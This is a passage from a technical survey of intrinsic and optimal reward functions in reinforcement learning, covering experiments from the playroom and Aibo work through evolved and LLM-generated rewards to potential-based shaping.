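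White's account of competence would suggest roughly this developmental order. The designers did not program it in directly, but they did choose objects of graded difficulty, with harder events that depend on easier ones. The experiment was also slow for so small a room, with learning curves that extend to about 25 million actions.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues gave extrinsic reward only for the monkey's cry and compared two agents that started with no knowledge of the task. One learned from extrinsic reward alone, using single actions. The other also had intrinsic reward and built up skills. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the second agent needed far fewer steps between extrinsic rewards. They saw this as a clear advantage of learning with intrinsic reward.

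### Were the skills or the reward responsible?

One agent in that comparison had both intrinsic reward and skills, while the other had neither. A fair test of the reward needs a third agent that creates options for salient events and practises them whenever it happens to, but gets no intrinsic reward for doing so.

Barto and Şimşek ran this test in 2005 and found that the skills accounted for the gain. The agent with a skill hierarchy did much better than the agent with single actions, and adding intrinsic reward did not improve its performance. Weighting intrinsic reward heavily made learning worse.

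They traced the failure to two faults. The reward was too persistent, in that the agent kept valuing certain actions highly long after the reward for them had gone. This can happen because an agent corrects an action's value only by taking the action again. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the value of an action that is no longer rewarded takes 22 more tries to fall below a tenth of its old level. The reward was also too local. Its influence on behaviour tended to stay close to the event that produced it, so an agent on the other side of the room had little reason to walk to the switch.

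Barto and Şimşek then tried a different intrinsic reward, based on changes in the option models. At each step, the reward is the sum of the changes in the agent's predictions of reaching each option's goal. A rise means the option has become quicker or more reliable, so the agent earns reward for improving at a skill. Over a run, the changes sum to the total improvement, so the reward runs out when there is nothing left to learn.

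They tested both rewards in a simplified playroom where starting the music was the only salient event and the monkey's cry still brought the extrinsic reward. On average over 50 repetitions, adding the original reward was at best slightly better than using skills alone, and performance fell as the reward's weight increased. The new reward helped early on but later distracted the agent.

Barto and Şimşek concluded that defining an effective intrinsic reward was harder than they had thought. They also questioned the test itself, arguing that intrinsic reward is meant to build a repertoire for many future tasks, so an agent that spends time on this should be expected to do worse on its current task. That position is reasonable, but it also means that the 2004 result cannot count in favour of intrinsic reward, because it too rested on a single task.

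### A robot dog

The playroom had discrete states and exact sensors. Soni and Singh tried the algorithm on a physical robot in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*. They put an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, in a play area four feet square with a pink ball, a loudspeaker and a person. The robot had to get the ball, take it to the sound and then take it to the person, who patted the robot on the back. The pat, registered by touch sensors, was the robot's extrinsic reward.

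The robot started with several hand-written options, such as walking toward the ball and capturing it between its front legs. Its sensors gave it only coarse information, such as the amount of pink in view, so the current state often left out relevant facts and the Markov assumption failed badly. A ball at a given distance also showed fewer pink pixels in dim light, so Soni and Singh let the robot adjust its threshold for "near the ball" by trial and error. It settled on a lower threshold in dim light.

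They ran three conditions:

- With extrinsic reward only, the robot gradually got better at the task.
- With intrinsic reward as well, it learned new skills as it went along. It lost interest in reaching the sound without the ball and moved on to reaching it with the ball. Its progress on the task was about the same as with extrinsic reward only.
- With extrinsic reward only, but with the skills from the second condition available from the start, it worked out the task quickly and was fairly consistent afterwards.

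These results agree with those of Barto and Şimşek, in that having the skills helped, but intrinsic reward made no visible difference to the task during learning. The evidence is thin, though, because Soni and Singh show only one run per condition, and in the third condition the robot benefited from about 25 minutes of earlier practice that the comparison does not count.

The robot also shows how much depends on the choice of salient events. Soni and Singh specified three: getting the ball, reaching the sound, and reaching the sound with the ball, which is most of the task. Stout and colleagues defend built-in salience by comparing it to animals' evolved readiness to notice the smell of food or the movement of a possible threat. These cues are specific to an animal's way of life but not to any one task. Changes in light and sound meet that standard reasonably well, but carrying a ball to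 a loudspeaker does not. A designer who picks events like that is writing a task-specific reward, which the internal critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

Singh and colleagues acknowledged that surprise at a fixed set of events was one of the simplest possibilities, and that it could not explain why many kinds of exploration and manipulation are interesting.

### Separating exploration from the task

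The 2004 algorithm uses both intrinsic and extrinsic reward to update the same behaviour values, so the agent pursues a mixture of the two. Barto and Şimşek had warned that this redefines the problem the agent is solving. They suggested making intrinsic reward temporary, or giving the agent a developmental phase with only intrinsic reward before a mature phase with only extrinsic reward.

Şimşek and Barto (2006), in *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, developed the second suggestion. They asked how an agent should act if it does not need to collect any reward yet and only wants to learn a good policy for later. Their agent keeps two separate value functions. The task values learn from external reward in the usual way. The behaviour values ignore external reward and learn only from an intrinsic reward, which measures how much the task values have just improved:

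rⁱ = p + Σ over states s of [Vmaxₜ(s) − Vmaxₜ₋₁(s)]

Vmaxₜ(s) is the agent's highest estimate so far of the value of state s, and p is a small negative number that discourages wasted steps. Using the highest estimate smooths out fluctuations. Initial values have to be pessimistic, because the method treats a rise in estimated value as a real improvement in the policy.

Şimşek and Barto illustrate the setting with a row of five states. The agent starts in state 5, and the only external reward is 1 for moving from state 2 to state 1, which returns it to the start. Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 1, all values start at zero and there is no penalty p. On the first trip down the row, only the last move changes a value. It raises the value of state 2 to 1 and gives the agent an intrinsic reward of 1. On the second trip, the move from state 3 to state 2 raises the value of state 3 to 0.9, and the agent gets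 an intrinsic reward of 0.9. The intrinsic reward is 0.81 on the third trip, when the value of state 4 changes, and 0.729 on the fourth, when the value of state 5 changes. After that, every value is correct and the agent gets no more intrinsic reward.

This rule is based on a second MDP, whose states combine the agent's position in the task with the contents of its value function. The ideal reward for a step in this MDP is the resulting change in the true value of the agent's policy. Without discounting, these changes add up to the difference in value between the final policy and the first one, so the best behaviour in the second MDP is also the best way to explore. Nobody can solve this MDP exactly, because it has too many states and the agent does not know the true values. The formula above is an approximation, and the behaviour values depend only on the agent's position in the task, not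 on what it has already learned.

This reward also prevents random events from rewarding the agent endlessly. Vmax never decreases, and it cannot grow without limit if external rewards are bounded, so the total reward an agent can receive this way is limited however noisy the environment is. The 2004 formula, by contrast, rewards unpredictable events indefinitely.

Şimşek and Barto tested the method in a maze with four exits worth 1, 1, 2 and 5, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. They compared it with acting at random, choosing the action the agent had tried least in its current state, and using the penalty p alone. Averaged over 30 trials, their method learned a better policy faster, with more accurate value estimates. The agent persistently stayed in places where its value estimates were improving, which spread the value of the exits back through the maze.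 This persistence was efficient because the agent was still learning from each visit, whereas persistence in the playroom was a fault.

They also used the method to learn a skill. In a grid with two rooms, the agent first spent a developmental phase learning an option for reaching the doorway. It then used the option in a test phase of 60,000 steps, on a task that started in one room and ended in the far corner of the other. Over 100 trials, the new method reached the best performance after much less practice than the alternatives, and it never produced a skill that left the agent worse off than using only single moves.

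This is better evidence for intrinsic reward than the playroom comparison, because every exploration method in the test learned the same skill from the same skill reward. But both environments were small. Şimşek and Barto also assumed a perfect discovery method that would recognise the doorway as a useful goal on the first visit, so the experiment tested how to practise a skill, not how to choose one. They left open when the developmental phase should end, and whether an agent with several skills to learn should combine the skills' intrinsic rewards or practise one skill at a time.

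## Searching for the reward function that evolution would favour (from 2009)

Researchers had proposed rewards for surprise at a salient event, progress at a skill and growth in estimated value, then tested them, with mixed results. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead asked where any reward comes from, including the reward for food, and what makes one reward better than another for an agent to start life with. Earlier designs, including the one from 2004, had added an intrinsic reward to an extrinsic one that the designer supplied. In the 2009 approach, the designer supplies neither, and a search tries many reward functions on learning agents and keeps the one whose agents end up fittest.

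Others had evolved rewards before, notably David Ackley and Michael Littman in 1991 and Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya in 2008. Singh and colleagues added a general definition of the goal of such a search.

### The optimal reward function

The definition takes four things as given:

- an agent A, with its learning algorithm and memory already fixed;
- a space R of reward functions that A is able to use;
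- a probability distribution P over environments;
- a fitness function F, which assigns one number to the history h of a whole lifetime.

When agent A learns from a reward function r in some environment, it produces a history h. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

The average E runs over the environments that P might supply and over the chance events within each lifetime.

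The agent learns from the reward r and never receives the fitness F, which measures how well it does. Reward and fitness can differ considerably. The discount rate γ applies only to the agent's learning, so a meal late in life adds as much fitness as an early one.

R includes the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives exactly when fitness rises. If F counts children, this reward might be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. It is the obvious function for a designer to write. In a longer 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues require R to contain it, so by definition the optimal reward produces at least as much expected fitness as the fitness-based one. Experiments were needed to show whether the difference is large and what the better functions look like.

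An agent with unlimited time and a suitable learning algorithm would eventually find the fittest behaviour from the fitness-based reward alone. Another reward can therefore do better only if the agent is limited in some way, such as by a short life or a poor model of its surroundings. Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion in economics in 2006. They argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by trying to maximise descendants, and that evolution gains by making people value food and sex only because they lack that understanding.

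The search over reward functions contains a second search, the learning each agent does within its lifetime. Since every agent gets the same reward function, that function can reflect only what is common to all the environments. The agent's value function, which it learns during its lifetime, captures what is particular to its own environment. Singh and colleagues match the reward function to primary reward and the value function to secondary reward.

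### Hungry and thirsty

Their first experiment used a six-by-six grid, split by barriers into four rooms connected by gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one agent's lifetime to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

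The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and lived for 75,000 steps. It knew its position and whether it was hungry or thirsty. The reward depended only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, each with several learning rates and amounts of random exploration. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
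| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus receives 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst does not reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way.

The penalty helps because it gives the agent feedback sooner. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking doesn't affect the reward until the agent has crossed the grid and eaten. Q-learning then passes the value of the meal back one move at a time, so the agent needs many trips to learn that the water is worth visiting. With the penalty, reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as the agent drinks, so it can learn to value the water before its first meal. The reward function contains no information about where the water is, so each agent has to learn that. The agent whose policy Singh and colleagues plotted went back and forth between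 the water and the food.

Only a narrow range of thirst penalties worked, and 0.04 worked best. If a meal is worth 0.5, it makes up for about 13 steps of thirst at that penalty, but little more than one at a penalty of 0.4, where staying beside the water starts to become attractive. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but those agents ate too little.

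The small negative rewards for hunger also encourage early exploration. The agent's action values all start near zero. If every hungry step gives a negative reward, the value of an action the agent tries drops below the values of untried actions, so it tries those next. A "simple" fitness-based reward, with exactly zero for hungry states, lacks this effect, and agents using it did very poorly. Singh and colleagues therefore made their main comparison with the best fitness-based function, which could assign hungry states a negative reward. Otherwise, much of the apparent benefit of penalising thirst could have come from better exploration at the start.

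The reward of 1.0 for being fed but thirsty is harder to explain. This state arises only when thirst returns just as the agent eats. Singh and colleagues left the fed states out of their calculation of the penalty because they were so rare, and fitness may not have depended much on this reward.

### Opening boxes

The second experiment tested whether the same kind of search would produce a reward for something like play. The grid was the same, but two of its corners held boxes. When the agent opened a closed box, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat the food inside. The box then opened fully and the food escaped. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step, and once closed it contained food again. Each meal added 1 to fitness.

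Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 functions of hunger and the state of the two boxes. In one condition there was food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so for 10,000 steps no behaviour could raise fitness. The best rewards were:

| Agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
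| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a hungry agent gets more reward when a box is half-open than in any other state, whether or not the box contains food. During the first half, when the boxes were empty, agents with the best reward learned where the boxes were and kept opening them. When food appeared, they began eating at close to their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

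The rewards also changed how the agents fed. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, while those with the best reward ran between the two and ate from both, which is faster in most of the layouts. As with thirst, the balance of the reward mattered, and some functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time but eat less.

In the condition with the empty first half, the benefit depends on the reward lasting. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add "shaping" rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Eric Wiewiora later proved that these are equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues point out that the effect of a shaping reward for handling boxes could therefore wear off before the food arrived.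 The rewards they found by search are a permanent part of the agent's reward function and can change which policy is best.

### A forager with a bad model

The 2010 paper replaced the Hungry-Thirsty experiment with one in which the agent plans. The world is a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from there. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor.

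The agent builds a model from experience and calculates the best plan at every step. But it assumes that its current observation contains all the relevant information. This is false here because the corridors it has recently checked are less likely to hold the worm. So the model predicts food where the agent has found it before.

Singh and colleagues searched over weighted sums of two rewards. One was for being fed. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. This is 0 for an action just repeated, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. It depends on the agent's history, which the internal environment stores, and not on the current state of the grid. They averaged the results over 200 sequences of worms:

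| Reward | Weight on being fed | Weight on 1 − 1/c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-based agent typically got stuck after about one worm, because its model kept predicting food where there was none and it had no reason to look elsewhere. Acting at random worked far better. Under the best reward function, an action the agent last took ten steps ago earns a reward of 0.89, about six times the reward for being fed, so the agent keeps revisiting the corridors. In most applications of reinforcement learning, a designer wants exploration to end once the agent knows its way around, but here the agent never stops exploring, because the worm's location keeps changing.

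The best reward did not fully make up for the agent's lack of memory. The shortest routes between corridor ends take five or six moves, so an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat around 1,100 worms in a lifetime. Later work on bounded agents directly studied how rewards can compensate for such limits.

### Is all reward internal?

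The claim that all reward is internal goes back to the 2004 account, in which the critic is part of the organism. Singh and colleagues now support it with the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards and reward signals. A reward is an object or event that makes an animal come back for more, while a reward signal is what the reward neurons produce. An animal learns from the signal, which always arises inside it. Singh and colleagues cite Oudeyer and Kaplan's *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007) for the same view.

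For animals this is hard to dispute, but it settles little, since the word "internal" then cannot help to distinguish curiosity from hunger.

For machines, the claim also depends on where one draws the boundary of the organism. Suppose an engineer presses a button that sends a number straight to the learning algorithm. If the receiver counts as part of the robot's internal environment, the reward is internal, but the engineer still decides what it is. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis allow that other agents may provide some reward signals after watching the learner's outward behaviour, and on the same page they maintain that all reward signals are generated inside the agent. Both can be true, because a signal can arise inside the agent while someone else controls it. To tell whether a robot is pursuing its own interests or its owner's, one needs to know who controls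 the signal.

### From eating to play by degrees

Singh and colleagues also argue that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. On their account, evolution makes an activity rewarding to the extent that the reward helps a learning animal reproduce. People call the reward extrinsic if the activity is closely tied to reproduction, and intrinsic if the tie is indirect. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. They add that one could, strictly speaking, call all primary reward intrinsic.

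The experiments support part of this. A single search, in which only eating counted towards fitness, produced rewards for eating, drinking, opening boxes and revisiting neglected places. This is good evidence that both kinds of reward can have the same origin, but things with a common origin can still differ in kind and not only in degree. Bones and eyes, for example, both evolved by natural selection but are different kinds of thing.

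The 2009 paper's own labels are also a problem for the continuum. Its headings call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Yet opening a box comes one step before eating, while drinking can come many steps before it, so if directness were the test, opening boxes would be the more extrinsic of the two. The labels seem to follow the ordinary intuition that thirst is a bodily need and fiddling with boxes is play. Singh and colleagues give no measure of directness that would settle such cases.

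Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, propose a single definition based on Berlyne's theory and use it to map the types of computational model. Such a definition classifies a reward by what it responds to, such as novelty or surprise, regardless of its evolutionary history. Under it, the forager's reward for neglected actions would probably be intrinsic. The reward for a half-open box is a fixed number that never fades with familiarity, so it looks more like a taste for sugar than curiosity.

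The evolutionary account explains why so many intrinsic rewards depend on memory and prediction, which Berlyne's list leaves open. A reward function can exploit only what all of an animal's possible environments have in common. Food and terrain vary from place to place, but every member of the species has much the same internal environment, so a reward that depends on the animal's own history is useful everywhere. The two approaches are compatible, since one describes what intrinsic rewards respond to and the other explains why animals have them. Only the claim that no feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward conflicts with Oudeyer and Kaplan's project.

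### What the experimenters chose

Singh and colleagues describe the rewards for play and exploration as emergent, but they designed their experiments in ways that favoured them. They included the state of the boxes in the reward space so that a function could encourage playing with boxes, and they picked the candidate values after some experience with the same environments. They set the rate at which boxes close so that running between the two boxes would be worthwhile. In the foraging experiment, they chose the reward for neglected actions because they expected exploration to help.

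This limits what the experiments show. The experimenters had already decided that boxes and neglected actions were worth considering, so the search determined only whether to reward them and by how much. Even so, the fitness-based functions were in the same space and could have scored best, and nobody would have guessed in advance that the right penalty for thirst was 0.04. But in nature, selection also has to produce the features, and these experiments do not address how it does so.

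The search procedure was not evolutionary either. In the two grid experiments, Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward function. They were not trying to build a practical method, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of states. With ten candidate values per state, four states give 10,000 functions and seven give 10 million.

### Evolving the function itself

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidates with genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs, here ones that computed a reward, by keeping and varying the most successful. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs in the Hungry-Thirsty grid, the search found a better function than the best of the 3,240, because the programs could use any number, not just those on a list. Adding the agent's position improved the results slightly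 more, although this took about ten generations to show. Niekum then added up to four inputs that were random numbers, and progress slowed relatively little. This partly addresses the worry about hand-chosen features, because selection picked out the useful ones. However, the useful features were still among the inputs supplied, and the experiment used the same small grid.

More recent methods use language models to vary the programs. In *REvolve* (2024), GPT-4 writes an initial set of reward functions, then alters individual components or combines the best parts of two functions. Each function trains a policy, which receives a fitness score and comments in ordinary language. Similarly, in *R²E* (2026), a model merges the two best-performing functions so far into a new one. A language model can introduce features that nobody listed beforehand, but it gets them from human writing about what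 behaviour is sensible.

In all of these searches, researchers still decide what counts as fitness. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) instead simulates a population of agents without defining a fitness measure or ranking them. The agents move around a flat arena, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

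Each agent's reward had two inherited weights, one on food eaten and one on the force of its movements. A child got its parent's weights with small random changes but had to learn its behaviour from scratch. The weights began near zero, and each run lasted 300 to 400 generations.

In all five runs, the weight on food became positive. The weight on movement ended slightly negative in three runs, which acted like fatigue and saved energy. In the other two it ended strongly positive, so agents were rewarded for movement itself and wasted energy while foraging. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewarding movement helps newborns, who have not yet eaten and would otherwise have no reward to learn from. When the food periodically moved to another part of the arena, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was plentiful, neither weight evolved much, because agents survived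 whatever their reward function.

One could skip the search and reward agents directly for spreading their genes. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) does this for groups of agents, rewarding each agent for every living relative in proportion to how similar their genes are. This is close to a fitness-based reward, as the term was used in 2010. The designer doesn't have to guess which intermediate goals matter, but the agent has to learn that eating today affects how many relatives are alive much later. The Hungry-Thirsty and foraging results suggest that a short-lived or badly informed agent would find this hard.

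### Does evolution optimise?

The split over movement also raises a doubt about the phrase "optimal reward function", because two quite different rewards persisted in identical environments and one of them was wasteful. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that this is normal for evolution. They follow Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms "satisfice" and do not in general optimise. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce, and anything that meets this minimal criterion can persist. Lineages also escape competition by finding new niches, and organisms as different as grass and grasshoppers cannot be ranked on a common scale.

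Part of this objection does not apply, because Singh and colleagues say in a footnote that their arguments require only that some rewards do better than others, not that a true optimum be found. Their definition also accepts any fitness function, including one that gives 1 to every agent that survives long enough and 0 to the rest. With that fitness function, the optimal reward is the one that makes survival most likely, and several reward functions may be equally good.

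The point about niches is more serious. The definition averages over a distribution of environments fixed in advance, so it cannot represent how organisms change the environments that they and others live in. When grass spreads, for example, it creates a way of life for grasshoppers, and with it a new set of useful rewards.

Hamidi and Deacon also object that evolution does not explain agency. They argue that natural selection needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain how such organisms arose, and they look to thermodynamics for an explanation. The optimal reward framework does not address this question, since its definition starts with an existing agent.

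In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) search for reward functions without a single measure of fitness. They keep a population of reward functions, each paired with a policy trained on it, and score every policy on every reward. A pair survives if its policy beats random behaviour and no other policy in the population does better on that pair's reward. One language model then chooses what kinds of behaviour to try next, based on the whole population, and a second writes the new reward functions.

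In a simulated card table and three physics simulations, this produced behaviour that was 1.8 times as varied, on their measure, as that of the same system without the planning model. They then trained a controller on ten new tasks to switch between the policies evolved at the card table. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller won more often than not against policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. The comparison does not count the training used to evolve the policies, and there were only three runs per environment. The physics of each environment also stayed fixed, so new rewards could change the population but not its environment.

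## Internal rewards for limited agents, and how to learn them (from 2010)

In the 2009 experiments, the best reward functions beat the fitness-based one, which can happen only if the agent is limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) applied this finding to engineering in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, with a human designer in place of evolution. They argue that because practical agents are nearly always limited, a designer should often give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own goal. The best reward depends on the agent's particular limitations.

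### Two sets of goals

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the same reward function that measures how well it has done. Sorg (2011) separates these two roles in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. The objective reward expresses the designer's goals, and the internal reward guides the agent.

The designer of a chess program wants it to win, but a reward that comes only at the end of the game gives the program little to plan with or learn from. The designer might therefore also reward it for taking the opponent's queen, despite not caring about queens as such. The program's goals then differ from the designer's. Sorg assumes that designers know what they want, which sets aside the separate problem of whether an agent ends up with the motivation its designer intended.

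An internal reward can help a limited agent even if the agent is bad at maximising it. Sorg acknowledges that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too, but the agent only has to behave in a way that scores well on the objective reward, and some internal rewards are much easier for a limited agent to use.

Sorg's first example is an agent with too little time. In a six-by-six grid, one corner has an endless supply of worms and another has fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. To eat a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it on the way, and a Q-learning agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps:

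| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

In lifetimes of medium length, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward therefore punishes it for eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. In longer lifetimes, a penalty for eating worms stops the agent from eating its bait.

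Sorg compared these agents with agents that used the designer's reward plus a constant, chosen separately for each lifetime to help early exploration. Those agents switched to fishing only when the lifetime was at least about 40,000 steps long. The switch also depended on the agent's other settings. If the agent took more random actions, it was more likely to eat the bait by accident, and fishing was worthwhile only in longer lifetimes.

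### Six kinds of agent

To make the claim precise, Sorg and colleagues define six agents. They treat everything about an agent except its reward as a setting, including its learning rate, planning depth and memory. A designer can keep the usual settings, search for the best ones the available computer can run, or, in principle, use the best from an unlimited set that contains every possible rule for choosing an action from a history.

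| | Usual settings | Best affordable settings | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | Conventional agent | θ-optimal agent | θ-unbounded agent |
| Best internal reward | F-optimal agent | Boundedly optimal agent | Unbounded agent |

The objective reward measures the performance of all six. Performance never falls moving right or down the table, because each search includes every option in the one before. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments the boundedly optimal agent does strictly better than the θ-optimal one, meaning that changing the reward still helps after the designer has tuned everything else the budget allows.

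The 2010 paper also conjectures that the benefit of a good internal reward vanishes for an unbounded agent. The θ-unbounded and unbounded agents should perform equally well, because an unlimited search already includes the best possible behaviour, whatever the reward. As written, the conjecture compares the boundedly optimal agent with the unbounded one. This looks like a slip, since it would mean that a good reward removes the effect of every limit. Sorg's thesis instead compares the two unbounded agents and treats their equal performance as a consequence of the definitions.

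Finding the best settings within a realistic agent's limits is usually intractable, so the experiments compare the conventional agent with an approximation of the F-optimal one. These comparisons don't show whether better settings would have helped just as much. Sorg and colleagues partly addressed this with an experiment in Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-link robot arm has to swing its tip above a line. They varied how finely the agent's value function divided up the possible positions and speeds. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than changing the resolution did.

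### How far ahead the agent can plan

Their first experiment uses the three-corridor grid with the worm, but the agent can see where the worm is. It learns a model of the grid, and its main limit is how many steps ahead it can plan, which ranges from 0 to 9. The worm is at most six moves away. Eating takes a seventh step, and the reward counts on the eighth, so a planning depth of 8 is enough.

Under the designer's reward, an agent that plans only three steps ahead sees no benefit in moving toward a worm five moves away. All its actions look equally good, so it moves at random until it gets close enough. Sorg and colleagues let the internal reward include the reward for neglected actions from the foraging experiment described earlier, which gives a short-sighted agent a reason to move through the corridors systematically.

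They searched for the best weights at each planning depth and tested them for 200,000 steps, averaging the results over 200 trials. At depth 0 the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so the internal reward made no difference. At depths 8 and 9 the designer's reward already produced the best behaviour. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped greatly, and at some of them it improved performance at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

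This result fits the conjecture about unbounded agents, though only in one small environment. It also suggests that changing the reward helps most when an agent is moderately limited, meaning that it can make use of a better reward but still needs one.

### Worse than chance

The second experiment returns to the forager with the bad model from the previous section, which can plan as far ahead as it likes but sees the worm only when standing on it. Over 200,000 steps, the averages of 200 trials were:

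| Agent | Objective reward per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Random | 0.0060 | About 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | About 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | About 23,100 |

The agent with the designer's reward ate about 700 times less than an agent that moved at random, because of how it builds its model. Before its first meal, the model contains no food, so every action looks equally good and the agent wanders. If it then finds a worm at the end of the top corridor, the next worm appears in one of the other two corridors, and none will appear at the top until the agent has eaten somewhere else.

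The model cannot represent this, because it uses only the agent's current observation. It estimates the chance of finding a worm at the top as the fraction of visits on which the agent found one. The estimate is 0.1 after one success in ten visits and 0.01 after one in a hundred, but it stays above the estimate for the other two corridors, which is zero because the agent has never eaten there. The agent therefore gets stuck, as Sorg describes, and repeatedly tries to explore the top corridor. A random agent doesn't follow these misleading estimates, so it eventually reaches the corridor with the worm.

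The best internal reward needs a large weight on neglected actions, both to encourage exploration and to outweigh the model's false predictions of food. With this reward, the agent reached about 65% of the score of the unbounded agent, which kept track of the corridors it had checked and used this in its plans.

### Avoiding what the model gets wrong

A third experiment tested an agent whose model was wrong in only one part of its environment, a dark room covering two squares that the agent's sensor could not tell apart. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that the agent would sometimes come out on the other side.

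Sorg and colleagues added two terms to the reward. One measures how badly the agent's model has recently predicted what happens at a place. The other rewards actions that the agent has seldom tried, so that it builds a model. In the best reward, the weight on prediction error was −0.963, which penalized the agent for going where its model predicted badly. The agent learned to avoid the dark room and take the long way around, and its objective reward rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 per step. The best possible score without entering the room was about 0.0903.

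This is the reverse of the playroom agent of 2004, which received reward for events that it predicted badly. The two rewards suit different situations, because practice improved the playroom agent's predictions but could not have helped this agent to model the dark room. The error measure also avoids a fault of the 2004 reward by averaging positive and negative errors before squaring them, so the errors from random events mostly cancel out if the model has the right probabilities.

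The same reward worked in a second environment, where a fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way the agent's model could not represent. Rewards tuned for either environment did well in the other, and so did a rounded version with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary result, but it suggests that a reward can compensate for a fault in an agent without depending on the exact layout of the environment.

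In these experiments, the researchers chose the reward terms by intuition. For one kind of limit on the agent, Sorg derives the term mathematically. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every environment it might be in. Ideally, it would plan for how each observation would change those probabilities, but this takes far too much computation. Sorg's agent instead plans in a single average environment. Because this works poorly on its own, the agent also receives extra reward where its uncertainty is high. Sorg proves that with the right weight on this reward, the agent explores efficiently.

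### Shaping leaves the best policy alone

Designers already had a well-known way to change a reward, called shaping, which adds extra reward to guide an agent toward its goal. It can go wrong if the extra reward is chosen carelessly. Sorg cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and received a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction.

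Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 5. It receives 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. If it then moves back, it receives 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is discounted to −4.5 because it comes one step later. The two rewards total zero, so the agent no longer gains anything by riding in circles.

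The same cancellation happens on any path. The discounted total of the extra reward over T steps is:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) = γᵀΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀), with t = T

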